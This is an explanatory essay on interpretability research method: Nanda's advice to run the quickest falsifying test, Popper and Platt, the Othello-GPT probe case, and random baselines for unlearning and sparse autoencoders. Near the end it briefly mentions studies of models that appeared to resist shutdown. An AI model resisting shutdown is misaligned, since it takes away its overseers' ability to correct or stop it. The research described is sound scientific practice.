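# Finding the simplest experiment that could falsify an interpretability hypothesis

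## What Nanda advises and when in a project it applies

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a neural network works by examining its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input). Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has supervised more than twenty papers and published a good deal of advice on how to do this research. He advises that when researchers have formed a hypothesis about a model and want to build a case for it, they first look for the quickest experiment that could falsify it, which means showing it to be false or too improbable to keep working on.

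*How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) gives the sample hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the end-of-turn token. A chat model reads a conversation as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or special markers such as the one that closes the user's turn. The hypothesis is reasonable because the model computes separate activations at every token, it can use them in whatever it writes later, and the end of the turn is the first point at which the whole request is available.

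A researcher who liked the guess could easily spend a month testing it with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to read a property off a model's activations along one direction. The researcher would label a few thousand prompts by topic, language and tone, train probes on the end-of-turn activations in every layer, repeat this on several models and chart the high accuracy. But the accuracy could be just as high if the model never used the information. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda called probing a purely correlational technique for this reason. He added that a powerful enough probe can compute the property itself. With GPT-3 as the probe, one could tell nouns from verbs in the activations of a very weak model without learning whether that model distinguishes them. He still supports using simple probes, and told 80,000 Hours,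 a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that he had become "a big convert" to them.

Nanda gives only the hypothesis, so the test described here is an illustration. It takes about an hour. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, one asking for a lentil soup recipe and the other asking how to mend a bicycle tyre. They then run the soup prompt again, but overwrite the model's activations at the end-of-turn token with those from the bicycle prompt. This is a causal intervention, which means changing a prompt or an internal activation to see whether the behaviour changes. If the model relies on a summary at that token, the reply should drift towards bicycles, or at least become a worse soup recipe. If the recipe is unchanged, and the same happens with twenty other pairs, that is strong evidence against the claim that the model relies on such a summary. The model is evidently getting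 what it needs from the prompt itself, and the token holds at most some information that the model doesn't use.

If the reply instead degrades badly, that result still needs a baseline, a simple or random alternative to compare it with. For example, the experimenter could overwrite the activations at a comma in the middle of the prompt. If that degrades the reply just as badly, the end-of-turn token isn't special. Nanda complained to The Inside View that researchers often produce a number, decide it is big, and never check what they would have got by shuffling the data or guessing at random.

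### The four stages of a project

Nanda divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation, each with its own goal. Ideation means choosing a problem, which can be slow, though a beginner with a mentor can take one from the mentor. Exploration starts from a question as loose as "what changes in a language model when its developers fine-tune it for chat?" Its goal is to gain information by any means, such as plotting things, reading outputs or varying prompts. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck here because they believe they are already in the understanding stage, and feel bad about having no clear hypothesis. He considers the confusion normal and says that working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project.

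The understanding stage begins once the researcher has hypotheses specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would support or contradict them. The goal is to become convinced that the hypotheses are true or false. In the distillation stage, the researcher condenses the findings into a few claims and gathers enough evidence to persuade a sceptical outsider, a higher standard than persuading oneself. Writing up tends to reveal missing experiments, so a project can return to understanding or even exploration.

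The search for a falsifying experiment belongs mainly to the understanding stage, because no experiment could contradict a loose question such as "what changes during chat fine-tuning?" Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, adds that the usual picture of hypothesis testing can mislead an explorer, since it assumes that one can list all the hypotheses. He thinks "something I haven't thought of yet" should normally get most of the probability. If so, ruling out one of two candidates does little to support the other. He also warns against too much scepticism, because someone who refuses to follow up a promising but unproven idea will never understand it well enough to design a good experiment. Believing something false for a few days does little harm, as long as new information keeps arriving and the researcher keeps trying to disprove the belief.

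Exploration has its own version of the advice, under the heading "fail fast". Nanda counts weeks or months of effort on a doomed direction among the largest wastes of time in research, and asks how a researcher could discover that it is doomed "as fast as humanly possible". Researchers in the understanding stage try to falsify a prediction of the hypothesis, while those in exploration test whatever basic assumption makes the topic seem interesting. Somebody interested in the end-of-turn token might begin by deleting it from fifty prompts and reading the replies. If nothing changes, the model can apparently do without it, and the topic looks much less promising.

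### From a hypothesis to an experiment

"The simplest experiment that could falsify it" summarizes a routine that Nanda describes in several posts from 2025. The first step is to write the hypothesis down. He also wants researchers to track which results they got before formulating a claim and which they got after, because a successful prediction is more impressive than an explanation fitted to existing results.

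Next, the researcher sets a five-minute timer and lists the ways in which the hypothesis could be false. Those who get nowhere can write out the best possible case for it and look for the weak spots, or give it to a language model as the work of a friend who wants brutal criticism. (Nanda expects that this last trick probably won't work, but thinks it might help.) For the end-of-turn hypothesis the list might include these:

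- The same information is available at every token near the end of the prompt.
- The probe has latched on to a keyword, or to the length of the prompt.
- The "summary" is only a trace of the last few words.
- The information is there, but nothing later in the model reads it.

Then comes an exercise of the imagination. Nanda describes trying to simulate the world in which a hypothesis is true, thinking through what else would follow, and noticing which of the consequences he could turn into an experiment. In a world where the end-of-turn token holds a real summary, a model that could see this token and no other part of the prompt should still produce a reply on roughly the right subject. An experimenter can check that by blocking the later tokens from reading the rest of the prompt. (A garbled reply would be hard to interpret, since the blocking might itself break the model. A sensible reply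 about soup would be quite striking.)

Nanda looks in particular for confident predictions. A failed prediction counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis required it. An experiment is of little use as a test if the researcher would dismiss a negative result.

The next step is to run the "quickest and dirtiest" experiments that bear on those predictions. Nanda often prefers several of these, from different angles, to a single elaborate one. He recommends testing code on a small model before running it on the model of interest, and training on a small amount of data first. Before starting anything that will take more than half an hour, the researcher should consider whether something else would yield more information per unit of time. Once the result is in, the researcher should ask whether it was more likely under hypothesis A or hypothesis B, since a result that fits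 the favoured hypothesis may also fit its rival.

A quick experiment can still be a poor one, and Nanda separately describes what makes an experiment great. It "conclusively distinguishes between several plausible hypotheses", confirms non-trivial predictions that one of them makes, and is feasible to carry out. Nanda concedes that experiments rarely meet this ideal in practice. The most important requirement is that the experiment separate the rival hypotheses, which is close to what the biophysicist John Platt asked of a "crucial experiment" in the 1960s. An experiment is a decisive test if the rivals predict its possible outcomes differently, so that any outcome counts strongly against at least one of them. The month of probing would have been a series of confirmatory tests, which researchers run because the favoured hypothesis predicts the result, whether or not its rivals do too.

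This advice is in some tension with Nanda's recommendation to run quick experiments for "signs of life", early indications that an idea is working at all, because a sign of life is usually a confirmatory test. For example, a probe that reaches 90% accuracy after twenty minutes is a sign of life, but it does not address most of the list above. Such a run may be a sensible way to decide whether to spend another day on the idea, but it is not an attempt to falsify it. Surviving a rough test does not make a hypothesis a finding either. In the understanding stage, Nanda wants numbers where possible. Where only case studies will do, he wants them chosen at random, because it is so easy to cherry-pick unintentionally.

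The idea is older than the 2025 posts. In 2023 Nanda described three modes of research to The Inside View. In one, he had guesses about a model and repeatedly tried to confirm them. In another, he tried to "red team" his own hypothesis by looking for ways to break it. In the third, he was simply confused and poked around until he had more "surface area" on the problem, and he credited this mode with his biggest insights. In that account, he turned to red-teaming after an experiment went suspiciously well and he began to worry about wishful thinking. By 2025 he was recommending it as a reflex for any belief a researcher forms, which saves more time because the time-consuming work has not happened yet.

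### Why he is so sceptical

Nanda's reasons are mostly judgements from experience. In the bluntest, he argues that an exciting result is more likely to be false than an ordinary one, because most true results are not exciting while a fair number of false ones are. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 out of 100 new results are true and 2 of those are exciting, while 27 of the 80 false ones look exciting. Then only 2 of the 29 exciting results are true, about 7%, compared with 20% of all results. The argument is valid, but it assumes that false results are exciting more often than true ones, and he does not offer a count. The assumption is plausible, since a bug or a badly chosen comparison can produce an effect of any size.

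He also says that one of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is a simple, boring explanation that nobody tested. One example is a method for making a language model unlearn things. The original paper attributed the method's success to a meaningful direction in the model's activations. Follow-up work found that the method added a vector so large that it broke the model, and that a random vector, one of the easiest baselines to run, did just as well. In another example, a novice finds that an early layer matters greatly for a particular prompt and builds a theory around it, although that layer matters greatly for every prompt.

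Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are "basically useless" for lack of scepticism. This is one experienced and demanding reader's impression rather than a measurement, but the advice would be worth following even if the true share were a fifth. His remark that having too little scepticism "just feels like doing research" is perhaps more persuasive. He has found that telling people to try harder to be sceptical does not achieve much, which is a good reason to use a timer and a list.

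Wrong explanations may also be becoming more harmful, as laboratories ask interpretability researchers for answers they can act on. In a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lewis Smith, Nanda and six colleagues described how the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of whole models to problems where it could measure progress empirically. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now helps investigate why models misbehaved in real incidents. If such an investigation identifies the wrong cause, the developers may well fix the wrong thing.

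In October 2026, Nanda publicly applied the same scepticism to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, and that the field had misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. If Cammarata is right, much of the effort that went into untangling networks was unnecessary. Nanda objected that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but in an image network with a few ordinary improvements, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. How much that figure shows depends on what an unreadable neuron would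 look like, and on how many random directions in the same network would pass as readable by the same standard.

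## What Popper and Platt say a refutation requires

The claim that nearly all neurons are readable has little content if no possible neuron would count as unreadable. The philosopher Karl Popper made this idea central to his account of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959). He held that a scientific hypothesis must rule something out, and that researchers make progress by looking for what it rules out.

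This follows from an asymmetry in logic. Suppose that a hypothesis H implies an observation O. If O doesn't occur, H is false, but H may still be false if O does occur, because false hypotheses often have true consequences. For example, if a chat model relies on a summary of the prompt at the end-of-turn token, then the topic of the prompt must be recoverable from the activations there. If the topic can't be recovered, the hypothesis is false. Recovering it wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because the model may not use that information.

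Popper concluded that a single failed prediction can refute a general law, but no number of successful predictions can prove it. He called a hypothesis "corroborated" when it had survived serious attempts to refute it, but denied that corroboration made it probable.

### Chamberlin's rivals and Platt's four steps

Popper's logic works for someone who has only one hypothesis, but Thomas Chamberlin, a geologist at the University of Chicago, had argued in the 1890s that having only one is dangerous. A researcher who thinks of an original explanation grows fond of it and, without noticing, begins to press the facts to fit it. Chamberlin's remedy was to keep several working hypotheses going at once, which "distributes the effort and divides the affections" and so makes it easier to give up any one of them.

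John Platt joined Chamberlin's rivals to Popper's disproofs in a 1964 article in *Science*. He called the result "strong inference" and set out four steps:

1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Design a crucial experiment, so that each possible outcome excludes at least one of them, as nearly as one can manage.
3. Carry it out carefully enough to get a clean result.
4. Start again with finer versions of whatever hypotheses remain.

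One of his examples is the DNA experiment that Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl published in 1958. James Watson and Francis Crick had proposed that DNA has two strands, but it was still unclear what happens to the strands when a cell copies them. They might separate and each gain a new partner, they might stay together while the cell builds an entirely new molecule, or they might break up and leave old pieces scattered through all the copies. Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen until their DNA was heavy too, moved them to ordinary nitrogen, and used a centrifuge to sort the DNA by density. After one round of copying, all of it had an intermediate density. This ruled out the strands staying together, which would have made half the DNA heavy and half light. After two rounds, half was intermediate and half light. This ruled out scattering, which would have produced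 a single density that fell with each generation, and left separation as the only possibility of the three that fit both results.

Platt cared about speed as much as logic. He admired a 1957 test of parity, the idea that a process and its mirror image follow the same physical laws. Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich thought of their experiment over supper, had rearranged the apparatus by midnight and saw the predicted signal by four in the morning. Platt wanted scientists to obtain "a high degree of information per unit time", and to spend half an hour or more each day writing out their alternatives and crucial experiments in a notebook. He also wanted them to ask what he called "The Question". On hearing a theory, they should ask "what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?", and on hearing of an experiment, they should ask which hypothesis it disproves. A researcher who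 had spent a month probing the end-of-turn token would have no good answer to the second question.

Douglas Fudge, a biologist who gives Platt's article to every new member of his laboratory, concedes in a retrospective fifty years later that its message contained nothing Popper hadn't already said. This undersells the part of the article most relevant to Nanda, whose advice is closer to Platt's than to Popper's. Like Platt, Nanda has researchers compare rival hypotheses, and he ranks experiments by "information gain per unit time", which is nearly Platt's phrase. He told The Inside View that a researcher who can come up with four hypotheses in five minutes is in a much stronger position than one who comes up with none. Nanda's post on research mindsets names neither Platt nor Popper, so it's unclear whether he drew on Platt.

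Unlike Popper and Platt, Nanda adjusts his confidence in each hypothesis by degrees, so evidence can be useful even if it rules none of them out. Platt regarded any conclusion short of an exclusion as insecure. Nanda's approach suits interpretability, where results are rarely as clean as Meselson and Stahl's.

### Incomplete lists and selective history

Fudge counted 1,320 citations of Platt's article, many of them from psychology, ecology and marketing. O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, raised eight objections to it, including that nobody can write down a complete set of alternative hypotheses. Platt had quoted the physicist Leo Szilard's remark that cells could make proteins in only about five ways, so that a few experiments would settle the matter. Someone studying a language model can seldom be so confident that they have listed all the possible explanations.

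This objection matters if the researcher wants to prove one hypothesis by eliminating its rivals, but not if the aim is only to refute one. Suppose, with invented figures, that hypothesis A has a probability of 25%, hypothesis B has 15%, and the remaining 60% belongs to explanations nobody has thought of. An experiment then rules out B. If the result was equally likely under everything else, A rises only to about 29%, whereas A would now be certain if A and B had been the only possibilities. B is ruled out in both cases. Nanda's allowance for "something I haven't thought of yet" already covers these unknown explanations.

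An incomplete list of explanations can also make a clever test a poor use of time. McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviews an experiment in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to find or approximate the truth than people who ran simple tests of a false hypothesis. McDonald agrees that passing a test counts for something only if failing it was possible. But he argues that nobody can show strong tests to be better in general, because that depends on how the truth relates to whichever explanations come most easily to mind. If the true explanation isn't on the list, we may learn less from a test that separates the listed ones well than from a cruder test with a surprising result, which is a good reason not to rush through exploration.

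O'Donohue and Buchanan also criticize Platt's history. They argue that he never showed that fast-moving sciences use strong inference more than slow ones, and that some of his main examples, read closely, don't show scientists using it at all. They add that he neglected important advances made in other ways. The parity story is a fair example of how selective he could be. The three physicists could do their experiment in a night partly because Chien-Shiung Wu and her collaborators had already spent months on their own parity experiment, and the three acted after hearing about her early results.

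Davis replies in *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* that Platt wrote an inspirational tract, not a formal method, and that both admirers and critics took it far too seriously. That seems right, and it answers most of the complaints about vagueness and history. It also means that Platt's article is poor evidence that his method speeds up science. Anyone who adopts the method has to rely on its logic and on how such tests have turned out in their own field.

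### When the failed prediction is somebody else's fault

The Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is the most serious objection for users of quick tests. A hypothesis rarely implies an observation without auxiliary assumptions, such as that the code works, that the experimenter is looking at the right layer, or that the labels are the right ones. If the predicted observation does not occur, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the researcher cannot tell which by logic alone. O'Donohue and Buchanan infer that crucial experiments are never logically conclusive.

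Popper admitted that a scientist can always save a hypothesis by changing something else. He proposed allowing such a change only if it makes the whole set of claims easier to test.

Interpretability has an unusually clear case in a model trained on the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own and changes their colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any of the games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was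 still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time. Linear probes on an untrained network were wrong at least 26.7% of the time, so training the network had made little difference. Nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

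This looks like a textbook refutation. If the model stores each fact about the board as a direction in its activations, a linear probe should be able to read it, but no linear probe could in any of the eight layers. The nonlinear probes' success confirmed some of the auxiliary assumptions, namely that the information was present and that the board labels were accurate. As a causal check, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on that board.

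The answer mattered because many methods in the field assume that models represent things linearly. Nanda recalls in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) that a truly nonlinear board representation would have made him notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability. He thought that either the model really stored the board nonlinearly, or it stored some simpler features linearly and the nonlinear probe computed the colours from them. Chris Olah, a founder of the field, had recorded a prediction that there was an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected a nonlinear one.

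Nanda found the answer by changing single moves and examining individual neurons, and he had no precise hypothesis about the labels when he began. One neuron responded to a white disc on a certain square and a black disc diagonally next to it when black was to move, and to the opposite colours when white was. He wrote in his notes that linear probes might be failing "because it's turn based". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it can find a legal move using only which discs belong to the player about to move.

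Some algebra shows why this makes a linear probe for colour fail. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then *m* × *t*. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product, so the probe would fail even if the model stored *m* perfectly along one direction. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Nanda suspects Li's probes had learned to do so.

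He was inclined to examine more neurons before testing the idea, but he was late for work, so he went straight to the test. He trained separate linear probes on black's turns and white's turns to keep *t* constant for each probe. The first long run worked. He got the main results in about 20 hours, although he had never trained a probe before.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then repeated the test systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), labelling each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers. Each team trained its own probes, so their figures for the same labels differ slightly.

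| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tried | 0.4% |

Since probing is only correlational, they also intervened. In 1,000 test positions, they changed the owner of one disc by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.723 without the intervention. The more complicated nonlinear method averaged 0.12 errors. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02.

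So the linear hypothesis was sound. The mistake was to assume that the model would sort discs as a human spectator does, which Nanda and colleagues describe as "projecting our preconceptions". They also say that their results don't contradict Li's measurements, which were correct.

A researcher who may change the labels after every failure can protect the linear hypothesis from almost any result. Nanda and colleagues come close to admitting this with an example from physics. Suppose a model computes gravity and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects. One could call that a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

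The relabelling of Othello was legitimate by Popper's rule, though, because it led to new predictions that could have failed. A probe trained on black's turns should work on white's turns once "mine" and "yours" are swapped, and it worked fairly well. Adding a single direction should change which moves the model predicts as legal, and it did. If Nanda had only insisted that suitable labels must exist somewhere, he would have made no testable prediction.

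Another of the team's predictions did fail. If the model works out legal moves from the board, its representation of the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, the model often had the moves right before the board was complete. Nanda and colleagues kept the board hypothesis but suspected that the model had more than one way of finding legal moves, so they tested whether it still used the board late in the game. Editing the board representation in those positions left 0.112 errors on average, against 1.988 without an edit, so the model was still using the board. They could only guess what the other route might be.

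Later work has supported a linear board representation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports up to 99.5% accuracy with the new labels in a separate test. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses as a baseline the board as it would be if no disc ever changed colour. A linear probe was right 98.6% of the time with the mine and yours labels, closing 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, but only 74.5% of the time with black and white. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the intervention in models trained on several versions of the rules. In at least one pairing, a probe from the standard game altered predictions in a game with different rules about as well as that game's own probe.

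Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, questioned a deeper auxiliary assumption, that probing is trustworthy. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a mapping between one model's internal representations and another's, in some runs without any matched examples. The representations were highly similar. This is good evidence that the models learn the layout of the board, but it bears less directly on whether they represent pieces as "mine" and "yours".

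How Othello-GPT computes the board is a separate question, and the simple hypothesis that it uses a single short algorithm has fared less well. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report from Nanda's stream of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, describes many local rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule marks a row of discs as the opponent's after a move at the edge, sometimes wrongly, and later layers correct the mistake. The researchers' best guess was that the model has only such rules, but they could not rule out a single short algorithm running alongside them. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, have since automated the search for neurons that follow such rules.

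## How to choose a test that is cheap and decisive

Nanda's Othello test took about 20 hours, and either outcome would have been strong evidence about whether the model represents the board linearly. Researchers can roughly estimate how much work a test will take and how decisive it will be before they run it.

The most important resource to save is usually the researcher's own time, since an overnight training run may need only ten minutes of attention. The standard measure of decisiveness is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The researcher updates on a result by multiplying the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio, so a result with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way.

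### The end-of-turn tests in numbers

Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis, discussed earlier, that a chat model relies on a summary of the prompt at the end-of-turn token. Test A replaces the activations at that token with those from another prompt, and the result is positive if the reply changes. Test B is the large probing study, and the result is positive if the probe's accuracy is high. Test B is often positive even if the hypothesis is false, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. All the figures in the table are invented or calculated from invented ones.

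| | Test A (swap) | Test B (probing) |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's time | 1 hour | 40 hours |
| Chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is true | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a positive result if it is false | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 4.5 | 1.36 |
| Probability of the hypothesis after a positive result | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the hypothesis after a negative result | 0.11 | 0.14 |
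| Expected information | 0.40 bits | 0.085 bits |

The last row shows the average uncertainty each test removes. A question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, and a settled question has none. Test A comes out positive 55% of the time, leaving 0.68 bits, and negative 45% of the time, leaving 0.50 bits. The average is about 0.60 bits, so the test removes 0.40. Per hour of work, it removes nearly 190 times as much uncertainty as the probing study does.

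A negative result from B would be almost as damaging to the hypothesis as one from A, but B comes out negative less than 18% of the time and takes the researcher 40 hours. A sensible compromise is to train one probe on a few hundred prompts at a single layer. If even that works well, the full study will probably come out positive too, so an hour or two of work gives the researcher most of the information the full study would provide.

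The case for A depends heavily on the 0.2. If overwriting almost any token would change the reply, the true figure might be 0.5, and a positive result would then raise the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.64. Overwriting a comma as a baseline helps the researcher estimate this figure instead of guessing it.

### Which test to run first

Many hypotheses have to pass several tests. If the tests are independent and one failure is enough to sink the hypothesis, then the order changes only how long the researcher can expect to spend. Let the first test cost *c*₁ hours and fail with probability *f*₁, and let the second cost *c*₂ and fail with probability *f*₂. The expected time is

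*c*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*c*₂

because the researcher runs the second test only if the hypothesis passes the first. In the opposite order it is *c*₂ + (1 − *f*₂)*c*₁. The first order is quicker whenever *f*₁/*c*₁ is greater than *f*₂/*c*₂, so the test with the highest chance of failure per hour should come first. The same goes for a longer list, since swapping two neighbouring tests doesn't affect the expected time spent on the others.

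For example, a one-hour test with a 20% chance of failure has a ratio of failure probability to hours of 0.2, while a ten-hour test with a 50% chance has a ratio of 0.05. Running the short test first takes 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 expected hours. Running the long test first takes 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 expected hours, even though it is more likely to fail.

*Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that Nanda recommends, gives a similar rule. Steinhardt used to do the easy parts of a project first, then hit an obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan. He now sorts tasks by how informative they are per unit of time, which he measures in two ways. The first uses the expected time saved by not having to do the later tasks, and gives the same order as *f*/*c*. The second assumes that failure can happen at any time during a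 task. If a task takes *T* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, its failure rate is −ln(*p*)/*T*, and the task with the highest rate goes first.

The two measures, expected time saved and failure rate per hour, can rank tasks differently. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average, against 18 for the hard task. But the failure rate is 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, which favors doing the hard task first, because a four-hour task that is going to fail may do so after twenty minutes. The choice hardly matters here, because the better order saves six minutes if failure shows only at the end of a task and less than two if it can show partway through. Steinhardt admits that such numbers are made up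 in practice, and a researcher who spends half an hour refining them has probably lost more time than the right order could save.

In *Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals*, a preliminary paper on projects whose parts must all succeed, Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026) derive the *f*/*c* rule for parts that can be tried only once. The title refers to well-known management advice that anyone who wants a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal should train the monkey before building the pedestal. They show that the pedestal should sometimes come first, if there is any doubt about it and a quick way to resolve that doubt.

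Their main model covers work that never fails outright but looks less promising as time passes. The best plan for such work is to stay with one part until it succeeds or the whole project is no longer worthwhile. If the reward is very large, the best part to start with is the one that would succeed fastest if it is possible at all. Searching for a linear probe that works fits this model, since the search never reaches a point that counts as failure. A researcher who wants to treat the search as a test has to decide in advance how long it will last.

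A less obvious weakness of the *f*/*c* rule is that it would rank a broken test first, because a broken test takes little effort to run and nearly always fails. The rule works only for tests whose failure the researcher would believe. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment gives little information by itself, because it may have tried only a thousandth of the ways to carry out an idea. This matters more for a broad claim such as "probes can detect lying" than for a claim about what one model does at one token, which can be tested in fewer ways.

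### Three kinds of cheap test

Researchers usually have some idea of what they would see if their hypothesis were true, but they are much less likely to know how often they would see the same thing if it were false (the denominator of the likelihood ratio). One easy way to find out is to rerun the experiment with the part of the method that supposedly explains its success removed or replaced with something random.

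The unlearning method that Nanda uses as a warning came from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The method trains a model so that hazardous text pushes its activations in a chosen direction, while ordinary text leaves them roughly unchanged. In an early version, the researchers found the direction by comparing activations on prompts that called the model a novice at some topic with activations on prompts that called it an expert. They argued that this was more precise than pushing in a generic direction. A later version, called RMU, used a random direction instead. The table gives the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning, where guessing would score 25%.

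| Direction | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice minus expert | 65.5% to 29.3% | 42.9% to 24.9% | 58.5% to 57.0% |
| Random | 63.7% to 31.2% | 44.0% to 28.2% | 58.1% to 57.1% |

The comparison is imperfect because the starting scores differ a little between versions. The random direction removed slightly less than the original one, but it still achieved nearly all of the effect, so the original direction's meaning can't have mattered much.

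The same paper also reports a test that did not separate the rival explanations. The researchers ran an automated search for prompts that would extract hazardous answers from Yi-34B, a larger model. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on the original model, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They took this as a sign that the unlearning was robust, but we would also expect gibberish if the method had simply broken the model on those topics.

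The way a random replacement is drawn can also change the result. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that in a related method, a random vector chosen once at the start cut a model's score on the hazardous questions from 54.4% to 26.5%. When the researchers drew a new random vector at every training step, the model failed to unlearn, which they attributed to conflicting pushes cancelling out. Someone who tried only the changing vectors might have wrongly concluded that the direction had to be meaningful.

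Another test that takes little effort is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions, or latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept the model uses. They often check this by having a language model describe the texts that activate a latent, then measuring how well the description predicts the latent's activity on other texts.

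Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while a control that fed the trained model random noise in place of words scored close to chance. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned.

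In the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several people accepted the result but blamed the scoring. A random network still responds to each word consistently, so the autoencoder finds latents that are active on a single word, such as "trainers", which a language model can describe very easily. Heap and colleagues' own results support this explanation: latents in later layers of the trained model were active on a wider variety of words, while those in the random models were active on only one or a few. They also say that sparse autoencoders may still capture more from trained models. So the control undermines the claim that high scores are enough, but leaves open whether the latents are real.

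Anthropic ran this control in 2023 on a one-layer model and found the random version's latents hard to interpret, except for the single-word ones. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random scores in their smaller models than in their larger ones. Someone who ran the control only on a small model to save time could therefore have wrongly trusted the scores.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their baselines scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). However, one of the three baselines is less random than it sounds, because each direction can move until its cosine similarity with its random starting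 point falls to 0.8. That leaves room for a similarity of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to the starting point.

The results were more worrying on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, where the right answer was known. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real models, each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, but adding a frozen baseline to such a study takes very little of a researcher's time.

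The quickest test is often to vary the prompt, which takes minutes and requires no access to the model's activations. The researcher changes the one detail that the rival hypotheses disagree about and keeps everything else the same. For example, if a model refuses a request, it may have recognised that the request is harmful, or it may be reacting to the word "kill". To test this, the researcher could ask it how to kill a frozen computer program, and then make a harmful request without that word. Any rewording also changes other things, such as length and tone, so it helps to try several versions of each request. Researchers supervised by Nanda started this way when they investigated models that appeared to resist shutdown.

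### Whether looking for disproof helps

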